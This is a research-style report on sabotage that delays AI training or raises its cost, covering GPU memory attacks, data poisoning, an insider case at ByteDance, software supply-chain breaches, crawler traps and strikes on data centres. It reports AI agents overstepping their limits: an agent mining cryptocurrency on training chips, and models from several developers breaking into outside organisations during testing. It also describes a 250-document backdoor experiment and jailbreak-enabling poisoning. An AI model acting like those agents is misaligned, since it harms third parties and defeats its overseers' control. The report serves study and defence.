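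Ordinary security tools may not help much. Five malware scanners failed to flag the corrupted add-on. Rahaman and colleagues recommend stricter checks on where software comes from, but note that a digital signature only authenticates a package and doesn't show what it does when it runs.

### What protection costs

Some defences also slow training. One example is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that a chip can detect and repair small errors.

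Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, showed why a chip might need error correction. They used a weakness called Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some memory cells so intensively that neighbouring cells change value. They changed eight bits on an Nvidia workstation chip with error correction turned off. Changing a single bit reduced the accuracy of trained image models by 56 to 80 per cent. The attacker has to run a program on the same chip as the victim, which can happen when a cloud provider lets customers take turns using it.

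This attack damages models and doesn't lengthen training, but the defence against it can slow the work of anyone who uses it. Nvidia recommends error correction as the main protection against such attacks, according to *GPUThor* (2026). *GPUHammer* notes that on chips with this type of memory, error correction can slow the chip and leave less memory for the customer's work. Having less memory can also slow the work, because a developer may have to divide a model between more chips. Amazon and Google let cloud customers turn error correction off.

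A developer who turns it on accepts a certain slowdown to avoid an uncertain loss. Suppose the defence lengthens a run of T days by a share c, and reduces the probability of an attack that would cost D days by p. On average, it saves time only if

p × D > c × T

Suppose, for illustration, that error correction slows a 60-day run by 1 per cent, adding 0.6 days. If an attack would add ten days, error correction is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of that delay by more than six percentage points. The calculation leaves out accidental memory errors, which give developers a good reason to use error correction even if they don't expect an attack.

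Error correction may not stop a determined attacker. *GPUThor* reports an attack that changed up to 23,500 times as many bits as earlier attacks on AI chips, and concludes that error correction is not a secure defence. Customers can avoid attackers who use the same chips by refusing to share them. This doesn't slow any calculations, but the customer has to pay for the chips even when they are idle.

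These costs may differ for frontier developers. Large clusters often use chips such as Nvidia's H100, which have a different type of memory, and *GPUHammer* found no earlier research on whether Rowhammer works against the newer versions of that memory.

Sharing a network creates a similar problem, because one customer's heavy traffic can delay the messages that another customer's chips exchange at every training step. A provider could reserve part of the network for each customer, but some of that capacity would go unused whenever the customer had little to send.

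### From small image models to frontier runs

The experiments differ in what the attacker controls and in whether they measure delay at all.

| Experiment | Attacker's access | Models and data | Effect on training time | Effect on accuracy | Defence tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and Li | 2–18% of training images | Small image models, 50,000–73,000 images | On CIFAR-10, from 31% fewer to 88% more passes | Less than 1 point lower | None |
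| Shumailov and colleagues, slowdown test | Order of the data in one pass | Small image model, 50,000 images | Recovery incomplete after 90 passes | 3% lower at the hundredth pass | None |
| Rahaman and colleagues, subtle attack | Software that runs the training | Nine combinations of image model and dataset | None intended | Aim of 1–3 points lower | Malware scanners, which raised no alarm |
| *GPUHammer* | A program on the same chip | Five finished image models | Not measured | 56–80% lower | None, with error correction off |

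All of these results come from image models. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of data poisoning, finds that the vast majority of research in the field concerns image classification. Rahaman and colleagues attacked language models, including one with almost 13 billion weights, but those tests involved stealing training settings and corrupting finished models.

The clearest difference between these tests and a frontier run is how training ends. Chen and Li's customers trained until their model was good enough or stopped improving, so harder data could keep them training for longer. A frontier developer usually decides in advance how much computing to use for pre-training. Harder data would then make the model slightly worse without lengthening the run. It would delay the developer only if they noticed the shortfall and trained for longer to compensate.

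Frontier models see most of their pre-training text only once or a few times. In this version of Shumailov and colleagues' attack, the attacker collects the data during the first pass and starts to interfere in later ones, so a single pass would leave little opportunity to interfere. The attack also requires training a second, smaller model on the same data as the victim's model. With trillions of tokens, that would take a lot of computing and be difficult to hide.

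The amount of altered data is another obstacle. Even 2 per cent of Olmo 3's training mix would be about 120 billion tokens. According to Rahaman and colleagues, real attackers typically control less than 0.1 per cent of open data, so someone who can only publish web pages is very unlikely to alter that much. An insider or a data supplier might be able to alter much more, but they would still have to get the text past the developer's filters, which neither Chen and Li nor Shumailov and colleagues had to do.

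Constant monitoring would probably expose any sudden loss of progress like the one in the data-ordering test. It is less useful against small effects, which can still be expensive on a large cluster. Private clusters prevent strangers from sharing a chip or network with the developer, but they don't protect against insiders or corrupted software that the developer's engineers install.

Scale might help the attacker in one respect. Shumailov and colleagues argue that larger datasets make it easier to plant harmful behaviour through the order of the data, because the attacker has more examples to choose from. They did not test this near frontier scale, and their argument is about damaging the model rather than delaying its training.

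The results probably apply best to fine-tuning and small experiments, in which developers often go through the same data several times and stop when test scores level off. The direct losses there are small. An $18,000 fine-tuning trial like the Olmo team's would cost only about $16,000 more if it needed 88 per cent more passes. A misleading result could cost far more. Developers use small trials to choose the recipe for a large run, and if interference made the best recipe look slow, they might choose a less efficient one, which would make the full run more expensive.

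## Reported incidents in training code and computing clusters

The closest public case to sabotage that delays AI development or raises its cost happened in a research team at ByteDance in 2024. The company accused an intern, Tian Keyu, of tampering with code to disrupt his colleagues' training jobs. Tian denied it at the time but admitted part of it two years later, and a court has ordered him to pay. Nobody has published how much time the team lost.

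### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 and told his university. The public learned of it only in October, when posts on Chinese social media said a trainee had planted malicious code in the company's training system. The posts estimated the damage at more than 8,000 chips and possibly $10 million or more. Some also said he had sat in meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless", as Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*.

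ByteDance confirmed the dismissal but called these figures "seriously exaggerated". It said that the intern belonged to its commercial technology team and had not affected its online business, commercial projects or large models. The headline of Rogelberg's article still presents the $10 million as fact. Other English reports say ByteDance denied losses of "tens of millions" of dollars, but the Chinese phrase is closer to "over ten million". The news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) repeats that phrase in *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026).

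The rumour is hard to believe. At $2 per chip-hour, 8,000 chips cost $384,000 a day, so the team would have lost $10 million only if none of the chips had done any useful work for 26 days.

In an internal notice, ByteDance alleged that Tian wrote and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack a research project's training jobs because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. Yicai's *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* dates the notice to 5 November. ByteDance also reported him to two Chinese associations that deal with professional ethics, according to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*.

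A Beijing district court accepted ByteDance's lawsuit on 25 November. The company sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, another 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* notes that it is unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, or to ask for so much. A brief TechNode item, based on a post by the Chinese outlet Southern Metropolis Daily, reports that legal experts consider the sum in line with direct losses such as wasted computing. The damages would pay for about 550,000 chip-hours at $2 each, or 23 days on 1,000 chips. But the figure is ByteDance's own claim as the plaintiff, and the press reports don't explain how the company calculated it.

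Tian repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigation. He said another intern was responsible, according to company insiders cited in Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training*.

He changed his account in October 2026, by which time investors had valued his new AI company at $200 million. He said on a podcast that he had used a chatbot to write a program that made another intern's jobs stop or hang, and that he had done this by hand about five times in roughly ten days. He said the other intern had been stopping colleagues' programs and the team's managers had done nothing about it. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026) quotes him rejecting the word "poisoning" and the claim that he had continued for two months.

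Tian also said on the podcast that he had never been short of chips and wasn't competing for them. In another interview, reported by Bloomberg and relayed by 凤凰网, he said he had shut down the other intern's programs to free computing resources for other researchers. So both he and ByteDance trace the dispute to how chips were shared, though they disagree about whom he was trying to help.

Former colleagues then circulated a long rebuttal, which three of them signed. According to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), they say the interference lasted four months and affected LlamaGen, an intern-led research project that used no more than 100 chips, and Goku, a video-generation project that ByteDance considered strategically important. Goku received a growing share of the chips from April 2024, and the former colleagues say it became the main target once it had more resources.

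凤凰网 found that two of the three named witnesses were joint first authors on Goku, so they were in a position to know, but they are also the injured party. Their document makes other accusations about Tian's research and urges investors to check his record before funding him. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new claims when the article appeared.

| | ByteDance, 2024 | Former colleagues, 2026 | Tian, 2026 |
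| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | June and July | Four months | About five times in ten days |
| Work affected | One research project | Two projects and some infrastructure staff | One intern's jobs |
| Motive | Unhappy with how the team shared resources | – | Objected to how the other intern treated colleagues |
| Loss | 8 million yuan | Months of debugging, with no total | Admits wasting people's time |

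In its first ruling, the court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract, and rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still open in mid-October 2026. Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the ruling, reported that Tian also had to forfeit all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of intern pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so it isn't clear whether the forfeited wages are included in that sum or added to it. He says he accepts the amount.

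Tian admits that he stopped or stalled some of a colleague's jobs, and a court found that he had broken his contract. The longer campaign, the effect on Goku and the size of the loss are still allegations. The court's rejection of the larger claim doesn't prove that the loss was small, since a court can reject a claim for damages because the evidence was weak or the legal basis was wrong.

The wasted computing would have cost about $24,000 if each of Tian's five admitted interventions ruined a full day's work on 100 chips, or about $580,000 if LlamaGen got nothing from 100 chips for four months. Goku's losses would add to this, but the reports don't say how many chips it was using. These sums also leave out the researchers' time, which the former colleagues seem to regard as the main loss.

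The former colleagues say that Goku's training kept going wrong from May to July. The team read logs, repeated runs and moved jobs to other machines to see whether the fault would return. It often didn't, so when a run recovered after somebody changed a setting, the team couldn't tell whether the change had fixed anything. With faults on only a few machines in a large group, the cause could have been the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. ByteDance's engineers have the same trouble with chips that fail intermittently. In this case, however, the former colleagues say that Tian attended the meetings about the failures, which would have given him a chance to influence which explanations the team pursued.

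The team found the altered code by chance on 30 July, when a member investigating another failure noticed changes on one machine that normal development work would not explain. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day the team found more code in Tian's personal directory, according to the same document. Such records are a basic tool of insider-threat programmes, but here they became useful only after someone suspected that a person was responsible.

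The former colleagues believe that some of this code altered the training process as well as stopping jobs. If they are right and nobody had noticed, the team could have ended up with a worse model, which would have made this a case of degradation. Because the team did notice, the harm the colleagues describe is mostly repeated work and lost months. This makes the case the best public example of cost-and-delay sabotage, although it involved a research team and ByteDance says its large models were unaffected.

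### Stolen computing time

Thieves can also take a developer's computing time to make money, usually by mining cryptocurrency, which means running repetitive calculations that earn new coins. AI clusters attract these thieves because the clusters contain many powerful machines.

The security company Oligo described one such campaign in *ShadowRay* (2024). The attackers had spent at least seven months breaking into clusters that their owners had left open to the internet. The clusters ran Ray, free software for spreading AI work across many machines. The attackers installed cryptocurrency mining programs and stole passwords and other secrets. In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign, in which the attackers joined hijacked clusters into a mining network that spread by itself. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet.

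That number is how many servers were open to attack, and most of them may never have been attacked. Many were probably not training models. Oligo set out to document break-ins and theft, and neither report shows that a particular training run finished late.

A model in training can also take computing power without permission. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes the development of ROME, an AI agent that carries out tasks by operating software. During reinforcement learning, ROME began mining cryptocurrency on chips reserved for training, although none of its tasks called for this. When security alerts flagged the activity, the researchers at first took it for an ordinary break-in. They write that the mining diverted computing from training and raised costs, but they don't give the number of chips, the hours lost or any delay to the model.

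The delay caused by theft depends on which computing time is stolen. If cryptocurrency mining takes a share of every chip's time throughout a run, the run takes correspondingly longer. If the thief uses chips that would otherwise have been idle, the run finishes on time and the owner loses only money, mainly on electricity or cloud rental.

Stealing computing time from a few busy machines can do more harm than spreading the theft evenly, because the other chips have to wait for the slowest. A cryptocurrency miner that takes a fifth of one server's time makes that server's calculations take 25 per cent longer, and if nothing else limits the speed, the whole cluster slows down by the same amount. On a cluster of 16,000 chips, the owner would lose thousands of times more computing than the thief gained. A thief has good reason to avoid slowing a run, because engineers would look for the cause,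 but a saboteur might want the slowdown even if it earned them nothing.

Deliberate theft that slowed a run would count as cost-and-delay sabotage, because the definition doesn't depend on what the attacker wanted. Whether an agent in training can act deliberately in this sense is debatable. The more basic gap in both cases is that it isn't known whether a model came out later than planned.

### Precautionary stops at OpenAI and Anthropic

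The longest stops on record at leading developers are ones the developers ordered themselves. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, although no outsider had sabotaged the company and its chips and data were intact. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, which was still waiting on 18 August, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted that run on 28 August.

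In the hypothetical 60-day run on 16,000 chips, an attacker who caused about 650 extra crashes would delay the developer by nine and a half days. A single incident might cause a longer delay if it led the developer to lose confidence and stop the run for two weeks.

However, the comparison overstates the loss because OpenAI paused only some of its training. Its staff could do other work during the pause, and could probably use some of the chips for it. If 16,000 chips had stood idle for two weeks, the lost computing time would have been worth about $10.8 million at $2 per chip-hour, but OpenAI has not said how many were idle or how long the pause delayed its next release.

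Some of the effects will outlast the pause. OpenAI introduced new software that monitors its models' actions and internal activity for signs of malicious behaviour. Deutscher reports that this takes extra hardware equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored work uses. If OpenAI had to fit the monitoring and the work into its existing hardware, it could do about 17 per cent less of that work. The company also wants alerts within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour, and has told staff to pause the activity within another 30 if they can't rule out that it is malicious, so a false alarm can also stop work.

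In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations during testing. It then stopped the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and had resumed most of this training by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also suspended outside testing of these models' hacking abilities and briefly halted its own tests.

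On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay for a different reason. Pre-training of the next model would start in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more, and Anthropic would extend it if its safety and security work wasn't good enough by then. SecurityWeek reported the news the next day. Amodei wanted better protection against theft of the weights and more reliable behaviour from the models. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, he described the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident or to any credible concern that one had occurred, so it doesn't show how much a breach can set back development.

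| Stop | Work that stopped | Length | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest planned run | The break-in at Hugging Face and the hacking ability of a new model |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Frontier training | Until 1 October | Its own agents' conduct |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Its own models' break-ins |
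| Anthropic, November 2026 | Start of pre-training | At least six weeks | Precaution, with no incident |

Anthropic continued smaller research projects during its six-week delay, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. It therefore probably wasted much less than $200 million, which is about what 100,000 idle chips would have cost over that time at $2 per chip-hour. The company also had to move technical employees to safety and security. Dozens had already switched, with more than 100 others to follow, and they can't spend that time on the next model.

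Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day wait before it uses a new, more capable model to help develop the next one, so that researchers can examine the new model first. Amodei wants the law to require such a wait, initially of 60 to 90 days. Neither proposal would necessarily delay the next model by the full period, since staff can continue work that doesn't need the new one.

These stops may understate the delay that real sabotage would cause. OpenAI was worried about what its models might do to other people's computers, and it could restart once it had better controls. A company that discovered an intruder in its training code would also have to work out which checkpoints it could still trust, which could take far longer than two weeks if the intruder had been there for months.

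Developers also have more reason to stop after a public incident, when customers and governments are watching. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry attributed the summer pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic directly to a letter that both companies had endorsed. A company that found sabotage privately might prefer to keep training while it investigated, especially in a close race.

### Cases that nobody finds or reports

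The public record contains only detected cases, and detection has depended partly on chance. Goku's team struggled with failures for months before anyone saw the altered code. If the culprit had removed it a week earlier, the team might still think its machines were unreliable. Anthropic found its models' three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. A developer that never does such a review could easily have incidents it doesn't know about.

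Companies also keep quiet about what they do find. ByteDance confirmed Tian's dismissal two months later, and only after rumours had spread. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, but Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired about it. The break-ins had outside victims who could have complained. Sabotage that only slows a developer's own training may have none, so the developer can deal with it privately, and it is unlikely to want to tell investors that an intruder delayed its work by a month.

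The shortage of reported cases doesn't establish that sabotage is common, since there would be few reports whether developers were hiding many cases or very few had occurred. Public accounts can also overstate incidents. ByteDance was defending itself against rumours of a much larger incident than the one it later took to court.

Even when an attack is known, it is hard to tell how much delay it caused, because no one can observe when the work would have finished without it. Goku was a new project on a growing number of chips, so it would have had crashes and slow machines anyway. Slow jobs were common at ByteDance earlier that year, mostly for innocent reasons. Some of the debugging between May and July was surely ordinary work, so blaming all of it on Tian would exaggerate the damage.

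It is also hard to tell how much delay the precautionary stops caused. OpenAI paused in August because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and because it was concerned that Astra, an unreleased model, was a critical cybersecurity risk. The company reserves that label for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. It might have paused because of Astra even without the break-in. And if Anthropic's chips or data would not have been ready in November anyway, the safety work delayed it by less than six weeks.

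Developers can estimate these losses better than outsiders because they have the original schedules and records of what each team did during the stop. The losses are harder to estimate when a software package or data vendor is compromised, since the effects may be spread over several developers who don't share their records.

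## Reported incidents in data supply and data collection

Data problems can delay a developer even when its finished model is unaffected. A vendor may stop delivering data, web collection may return junk, or the developer may have to trace suspect text and filter everything again. The best-documented case began in March 2026, when attackers compromised LiteLLM, a free software package. One victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to several leading developers. Meta then stopped working with Mercor.

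### LiteLLM and Mercor

LiteLLM is software that connects applications to AI services. Programmers typically download it millions of times a day, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The added code collected passwords and access keys from computers that installed it. In *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), FutureSearch describes how it first reported the problem to PyPI. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the versions were available for about 40 minutes. They believe the attackers got in through a compromised security scanner that could read LiteLLM's publishing keys.

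LiteLLM then also halted new releases as a precaution, replaced its keys and checked its last 20 versions for tampering. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates the next clean release to 30 March, six days after the attack. The halt probably delayed few users, because they could keep using older versions that LiteLLM had checked.

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data, and its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The company told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), it was the first of them to publicly admit a breach. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. Nolan notes that it was unclear how the gang got the data, and Mercor has not confirmed every step linking the LiteLLM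 attack to the claimed theft.

By 4 April Meta had suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* calls the suspension indefinite and says other major developers were reconsidering their work with Mercor. Both details come from unnamed sources who spoke to WIRED.

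Three months later the suspension still seemed to be in place. In July, Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, relaying a Bloomberg report, described it as indefinite and said OpenAI and Anthropic were still customers. The headline of Dina (2026), *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, presents Meta as a customer Mercor had lost. Mercor said its internal investigation had found "very limited" effects on customers' and contractors' data.

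None of these reports mentions a delay to any model, at Meta or elsewhere. That doesn't rule one out, since Meta would have little reason to announce it, but there are good reasons to think that any delay was short. Suppose a vendor stops delivering for D days, a replacement would take r days to arrange, and the developer already has enough data for s days of work. The delay is then

delay = max(0, min(D, r) − s)

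If a vendor stops supplying data for good and replacing it takes 30 days, a developer with enough data for 20 days falls ten days behind, while one with enough for 45 days loses no time. Meta had invested in Scale AI, one of Mercor's competitors, so it may have been able to replace Mercor quickly. Pre-training could also have continued without Mercor's data.

Completely replacing a vendor of this size would still take a lot of work. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $4 million a day in July, although the reports don't specify how much of that was for Meta's projects. A new vendor has to find suitable specialists and teach them what the developer wants, and the developer has to check their first batches of work. So r could be much longer for an unusual subject, such as a rare language or a branch of medicine, than for general writing.

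The attackers were after passwords and data, so this was a theft. The Next Web's account suggests that Meta was also worried about secrecy, because Mercor's files could show rivals how Meta trains its models. The reports don't mention anyone altering training data. The case would count as cost-and-delay sabotage only if the suspension delayed one of Meta's models or made it more expensive, and nobody outside Meta can tell whether it did.

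Mercor recovered quickly. Its annualised revenue doubled to $2 billion in the four months to July, and in November it raised money at a valuation of $20 billion, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). Other vendors fail without any attack. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama, which used to label data for both companies, told creditors in November that it was liquidating and blamed lawsuits.

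### The second LiteLLM attack

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October, despite the new release system built after the first attack. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the attack to a key the company accidentally exposed in May. Staff removed the file containing the key but forgot to cancel the key. The malicious version was available for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. That figure probably overstates the number of victims, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

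LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed it to replace every password and key that the affected computer could reach. A company with 1,000 such computers would need about 2,000 hours if each took two hours, or roughly one engineer's working year. The resulting delay depends on what the keys open. If running jobs need them to reach training data, engineers may have to stop those jobs or restart them with new keys.

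Within hours the attackers were also testing which AI models they could run on stolen cloud accounts. Running models this way leaves the account's owner with the bill. No organisation had confirmed a breach from the October attack when Martin's article appeared on 26 October, so no delay had been reported either.

### What traps and gates cost a crawler

Developers gather much of their pre-training text with crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and copy what they find. Many website owners now try to stop crawlers, some with tools that slow them down or feed them junk. These tools resemble sabotage that delays AI development or raises its cost.

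Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, introduced AI Labyrinth in March 2025. When Cloudflare suspects that a crawler is ignoring a site's instructions to stay away, it adds hidden links to pages written by an AI model. The pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site. A crawler that follows the links uses connections, bandwidth and storage on them, and its operator later has to filter out the text. Human visitors don't see the links, so Cloudflare can also use them to identify crawlers and block them elsewhere.

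A pseudonymous programmer released Nepenthes in January 2025. It generates an endless supply of pages that link only to one another, sends them slowly, and can fill them with nonsense. A crawler mainly loses time on each connection.

That loss is usually small. Suppose a crawler takes at most 10,000 pages from any one site, and Nepenthes delays each page by ten seconds. The crawler wastes about 28 hours on one connection, but it can keep thousands of others open, and waiting takes almost no computing. If each page holds 1,000 tokens, the crawler collects 10 million tokens of junk. A thousand such traps would yield 10 billion tokens, or about 0.17 per cent of the 6 trillion in Olmo 3's training mix, before any filtering. Developers already discard much of what they collect, and random nonsense is relatively easy to recognise. A crawler with no limit per site could lose far more, but its operator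 would probably set one soon after noticing the problem.

Anubis, released in the same month as Nepenthes, makes visitors do a small calculation before they see a page. The visitor's browser has to find a number that, after scrambling by a standard formula, gives a result starting with a certain number of zeros. If the result is written in base 16 and must start with k zeros, the browser needs about

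16^k

guesses on average. With k = 4, that is about 65,000. A processor core that makes 2 million guesses a second needs about 0.03 seconds. Even if a crawler had to repeat the calculation for each of a billion pages, it would use only about 9,000 core-hours, or some $450 at five cents an hour. In practice a visitor who passes can keep reading the same site for days without another test. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy made a similar calculation in 2025 and concluded that the price was close to nothing.

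Anubis can still keep out many simple crawlers, because they can't run the calculation. In March 2025 an administrator at GNOME, an open-source software project, reported about 81,000 requests in two and a half hours, of which only 3 per cent passed the test. Some of the rest may have come from people who gave up or had scripts turned off. A crawler that fails uses almost no computing, but it doesn't get the page. Its operator must then do without the text, license it or run a full browser, which takes much more computing than copying a page. Some operators now run browsers. Codeberg, a site that hosts open-source code, said in August 2025 that crawlers had become able to pass the test.

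These tools probably do little to delay a frontier model. Developers collect text continuously and already have large stocks of it, so a slow crawl holds up training only if the training mix depends on pages the developer doesn't yet have.

### Protection or sabotage

Crawlers impose costs on website owners. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for software projects, reported that a single crawler downloaded 73 terabytes from it in May 2024, which cost it more than $5,000 in bandwidth charges. Such traffic can also take a small site offline. Installing Anubis makes readers wait and keeps some out, but many owners consider that better than having no working site.

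Crawler operators see the same tools as a burden on reading pages that are open to everyone. Traps also don't distinguish well between companies collecting training data and archives or search engines. According to the instructions for Nepenthes, a site that uses it may disappear from search results.

The clearest difference from sabotage is that a crawler's operator can avoid the cost by staying away or paying for a licence, while the ByteDance researchers whose jobs kept failing could not. The website owner is also acting on their own server, usually to protect something on it. This defence is weaker when the owner wants to do harm. Nepenthes's creator openly calls it malicious software. Someone who set up thousands of empty websites just to waste developers' time would not be protecting anything. They would be attempting cost-and-delay sabotage, though by the calculations above it would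 have little effect.

### Poisoned text and the 250-document result

Some campaigners go further and try to damage the models. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026 by an anonymous group claiming to work in AI, asks website owners to give crawlers text designed to make models worse. Much of the text is code with subtle mistakes. If it worked, it would degrade models rather than delay their development. If developers catch it, the only effect on them is the added cost of detection.

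Developers probably spend more on catching code with small mistakes than on catching nonsense. Such code looks much like the ordinary faulty code common on the web, so a spam filter won't remove it. A developer may have to run the code or have another model review it. But Poison Fountain is public, so developers can collect its output and train a filter on it.

Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train R1, a leading model. Users could then get past the model's safety restrictions.

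Such cases became more worrying in 2025, when Anthropic and two British institutes published an experiment in which about 250 documents planted a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The documents worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much text. Banerjee and Aarne infer that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. That may be right, but frontier models are far larger than those in the experiment, and the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which is simpler to teach than a hidden loyalty.

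The result matters for the cost of checking because researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data. Suppose a dataset of N documents contains k poisoned ones, and the developer checks n documents at random. The chance of finding at least one is about

P ≈ 1 − e^(−nk/N)

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one poisoned document, a developer must check a random sample of about 3N/k documents, where N is the number of documents in the dataset and k is the number poisoned. If attackers needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the data, checking 3,000 documents would be enough for a dataset of any size. If they need only 250 documents, the sample has to grow with the dataset. Olmo 3's training mix would contain about 6 billion documents at 1,000 tokens each, so the developer would have to check 72 million of them. At one minute per document, that is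 about 600 years of full-time work, assuming the checker recognises every poisoned document. Finding one would not reveal where the other 249 are.

### What filtering again costs

Developers therefore have to rely on software, which can be cheap to run. Hugging Face reported in 2024 that a small language model scored 15 trillion tokens of web text for educational value in about 6,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $12,000. A filter 50 times as expensive would cost about $600,000, still less than one day of the hypothetical run on 16,000 chips. However, finding poisoned text is harder than judging educational value, so the low price is little evidence that such a filter would work well.

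False alarms needn't be expensive to handle either. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000 would flag about 600,000 in a training mix the size of Olmo 3's. Before training starts, the developer can delete everything the filter flags and lose only 0.01 per cent of its text, whereas having people read the wrongly flagged documents, at a minute each, would take 10,000 hours. Deletion works less well for specialists' answers, which are expensive and hard to replace.

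Costs are large when a developer finds the problem after training has begun. Suppose the 250 documents are scattered at random through the data for a 60-day run. On average, the first would appear in training after less than six hours. A developer that finds the documents on day 30 and wants to resume from a checkpoint that predates them all would have to restart almost from the beginning. At $768,000 a day, the lost month would cost about $23 million, roughly 2,000 times as much as Hugging Face's filtering.

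The developer might reasonably not go back so far. In the 2025 experiment, 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor reliably, so a checkpoint from early in the run could be safe even if the model had already been trained on a few dozen of them. The developer could also remove the remaining documents, continue training and test the model for the backdoor. Both choices save weeks of computing but leave some doubt about whether the model has the backdoor, especially if nobody knows what phrase triggers it.

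## Physical attacks on data centres and expert reviews of their security

A developer that finds poisoned text halfway through a training run still has its chips and can start again. After a fire or an explosion, it may have to wait for the data centre to be rebuilt. The best recent evidence of how long that takes comes from the Gulf, where Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres on 1 March 2026. News reports mention no frontier model being trained there, so the case is evidence only about repair times.

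### The strikes in the UAE and Bahrain

Drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). AWS, Amazon's cloud division, groups its data centres into regions. Each region has several availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power, cooling and network connections. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the UAE region lost two of its three zones and the Bahrain region lost one.

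The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power. Fires broke out, and in some places the water used to put them out caused further damage.

Banks, payment firms and delivery apps across the region lost services after Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because of its suspected role in US military and intelligence work. The motive seems to have been military, but the attack would still count as sabotage of AI development if the damage had delayed work on a model.

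AWS could fix some of the problems with software. It prioritized its storage and database services because many other services depend on them, but some of the recovery had to wait for physical repairs, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. On 30 April the company said restoring its operations would take several more months. It had also stopped billing in the region, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026), so it was losing revenue as well as paying for repairs.

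By the next full account, on 15 September, AWS had given up on recovering data that customers kept only in one of the UAE zones and had exhausted every option for data left in Bahrain, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

| 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | Two of three zones lost | One zone lost |
| April | Months of repairs expected | Second zone disrupted and the whole region unavailable |
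| 15 September | Data in one zone unrecoverable, work continuing on the other two | Remaining data unrecoverable |
| Next update promised | "In the coming months" | Early 2027 |

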